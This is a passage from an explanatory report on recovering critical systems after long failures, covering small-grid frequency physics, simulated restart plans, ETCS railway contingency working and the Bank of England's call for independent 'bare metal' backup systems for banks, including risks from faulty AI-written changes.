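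Operators have to reconnect customers in small blocks because a small grid stores little energy. Suppose an island at 50 Hz has 1,000 megawatt-seconds stored in its machines, and operators connect a district that draws 20 MW. Until the generators respond, the frequency falls at 50 × 20 ÷ (2 × 1,000) = 0.5 Hz per second. On the full grid, with 200,000 megawatt-seconds, the same load would make it fall 200 times more slowly. After a long blackout, many heaters and refrigerators start at once, so the district may draw much more than usual.

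EOP-005 allows an operator to check its restart plan by simulation, which is sensible because a full test would mean blacking out a region. But the simulation may use the same network data as the control room. If an AI-written change has recorded the wrong connection for one line, the plan can work in the simulation and fail on the real grid. The test of each starting station is less likely to give a false pass, because the station has to start without outside power.

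Railways have no fixed recovery time because the safe response to a failure is to stop the trains. European rules require the company that runs the tracks to agree on contingency measures with the train companies and publish them. On an ETCS line, a signaller can authorise a driver, in writing or by dictation, to move without a normal movement authority. The onboard computer then enforces a low speed, by default 40 km/h, but the driver and signaller, rather than the computer, have to protect the train from others on the line.

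A railway that rehearses only the computer restart will miss the riskiest part of a long failure. Staff also need to practise using dictated instructions, rescuing passengers between stations and returning to normal signalling. The rehearsal should also include copying the logs before anyone clears a database, so that staff do not lose the evidence as they did on the Cambrian line.

### The call for "bare metal" recovery

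On 15 October 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that the Bank was working with banks on "bare metal" recovery for their core services. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026) defines this as a system completely independent of a bank's main technology that can take over if attackers compromise it. Engineers more often use the term for rebuilding a system on an empty computer. The Insider reports that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for preparations for this second kind of recovery in a letter to the G20 countries, asking financial institutions to be ready to restore critical systems and data from scratch.

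Both warnings concern attacks that use AI, and neither is binding. *When machines attack*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, finds that authorities are mostly strengthening their existing recovery rules rather than writing new ones for AI.

An independent system could also protect a bank from a faulty AI-written change, as long as the change never reaches it. If one coding agent maintains both systems, or if both take their programs from the same store of approved files, they can share a defect. The independent system also needs recent balances. Copying them continuously could carry over corrupted balances, while a copy from the previous night would lack the day's payments.

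A bank that builds an independent backup system should also rehearse the return to its main one, including how to transfer the payments made on the backup. Doubts about that return were one reason the Bank of England left its backup system, MIRS, switched off in 2014.
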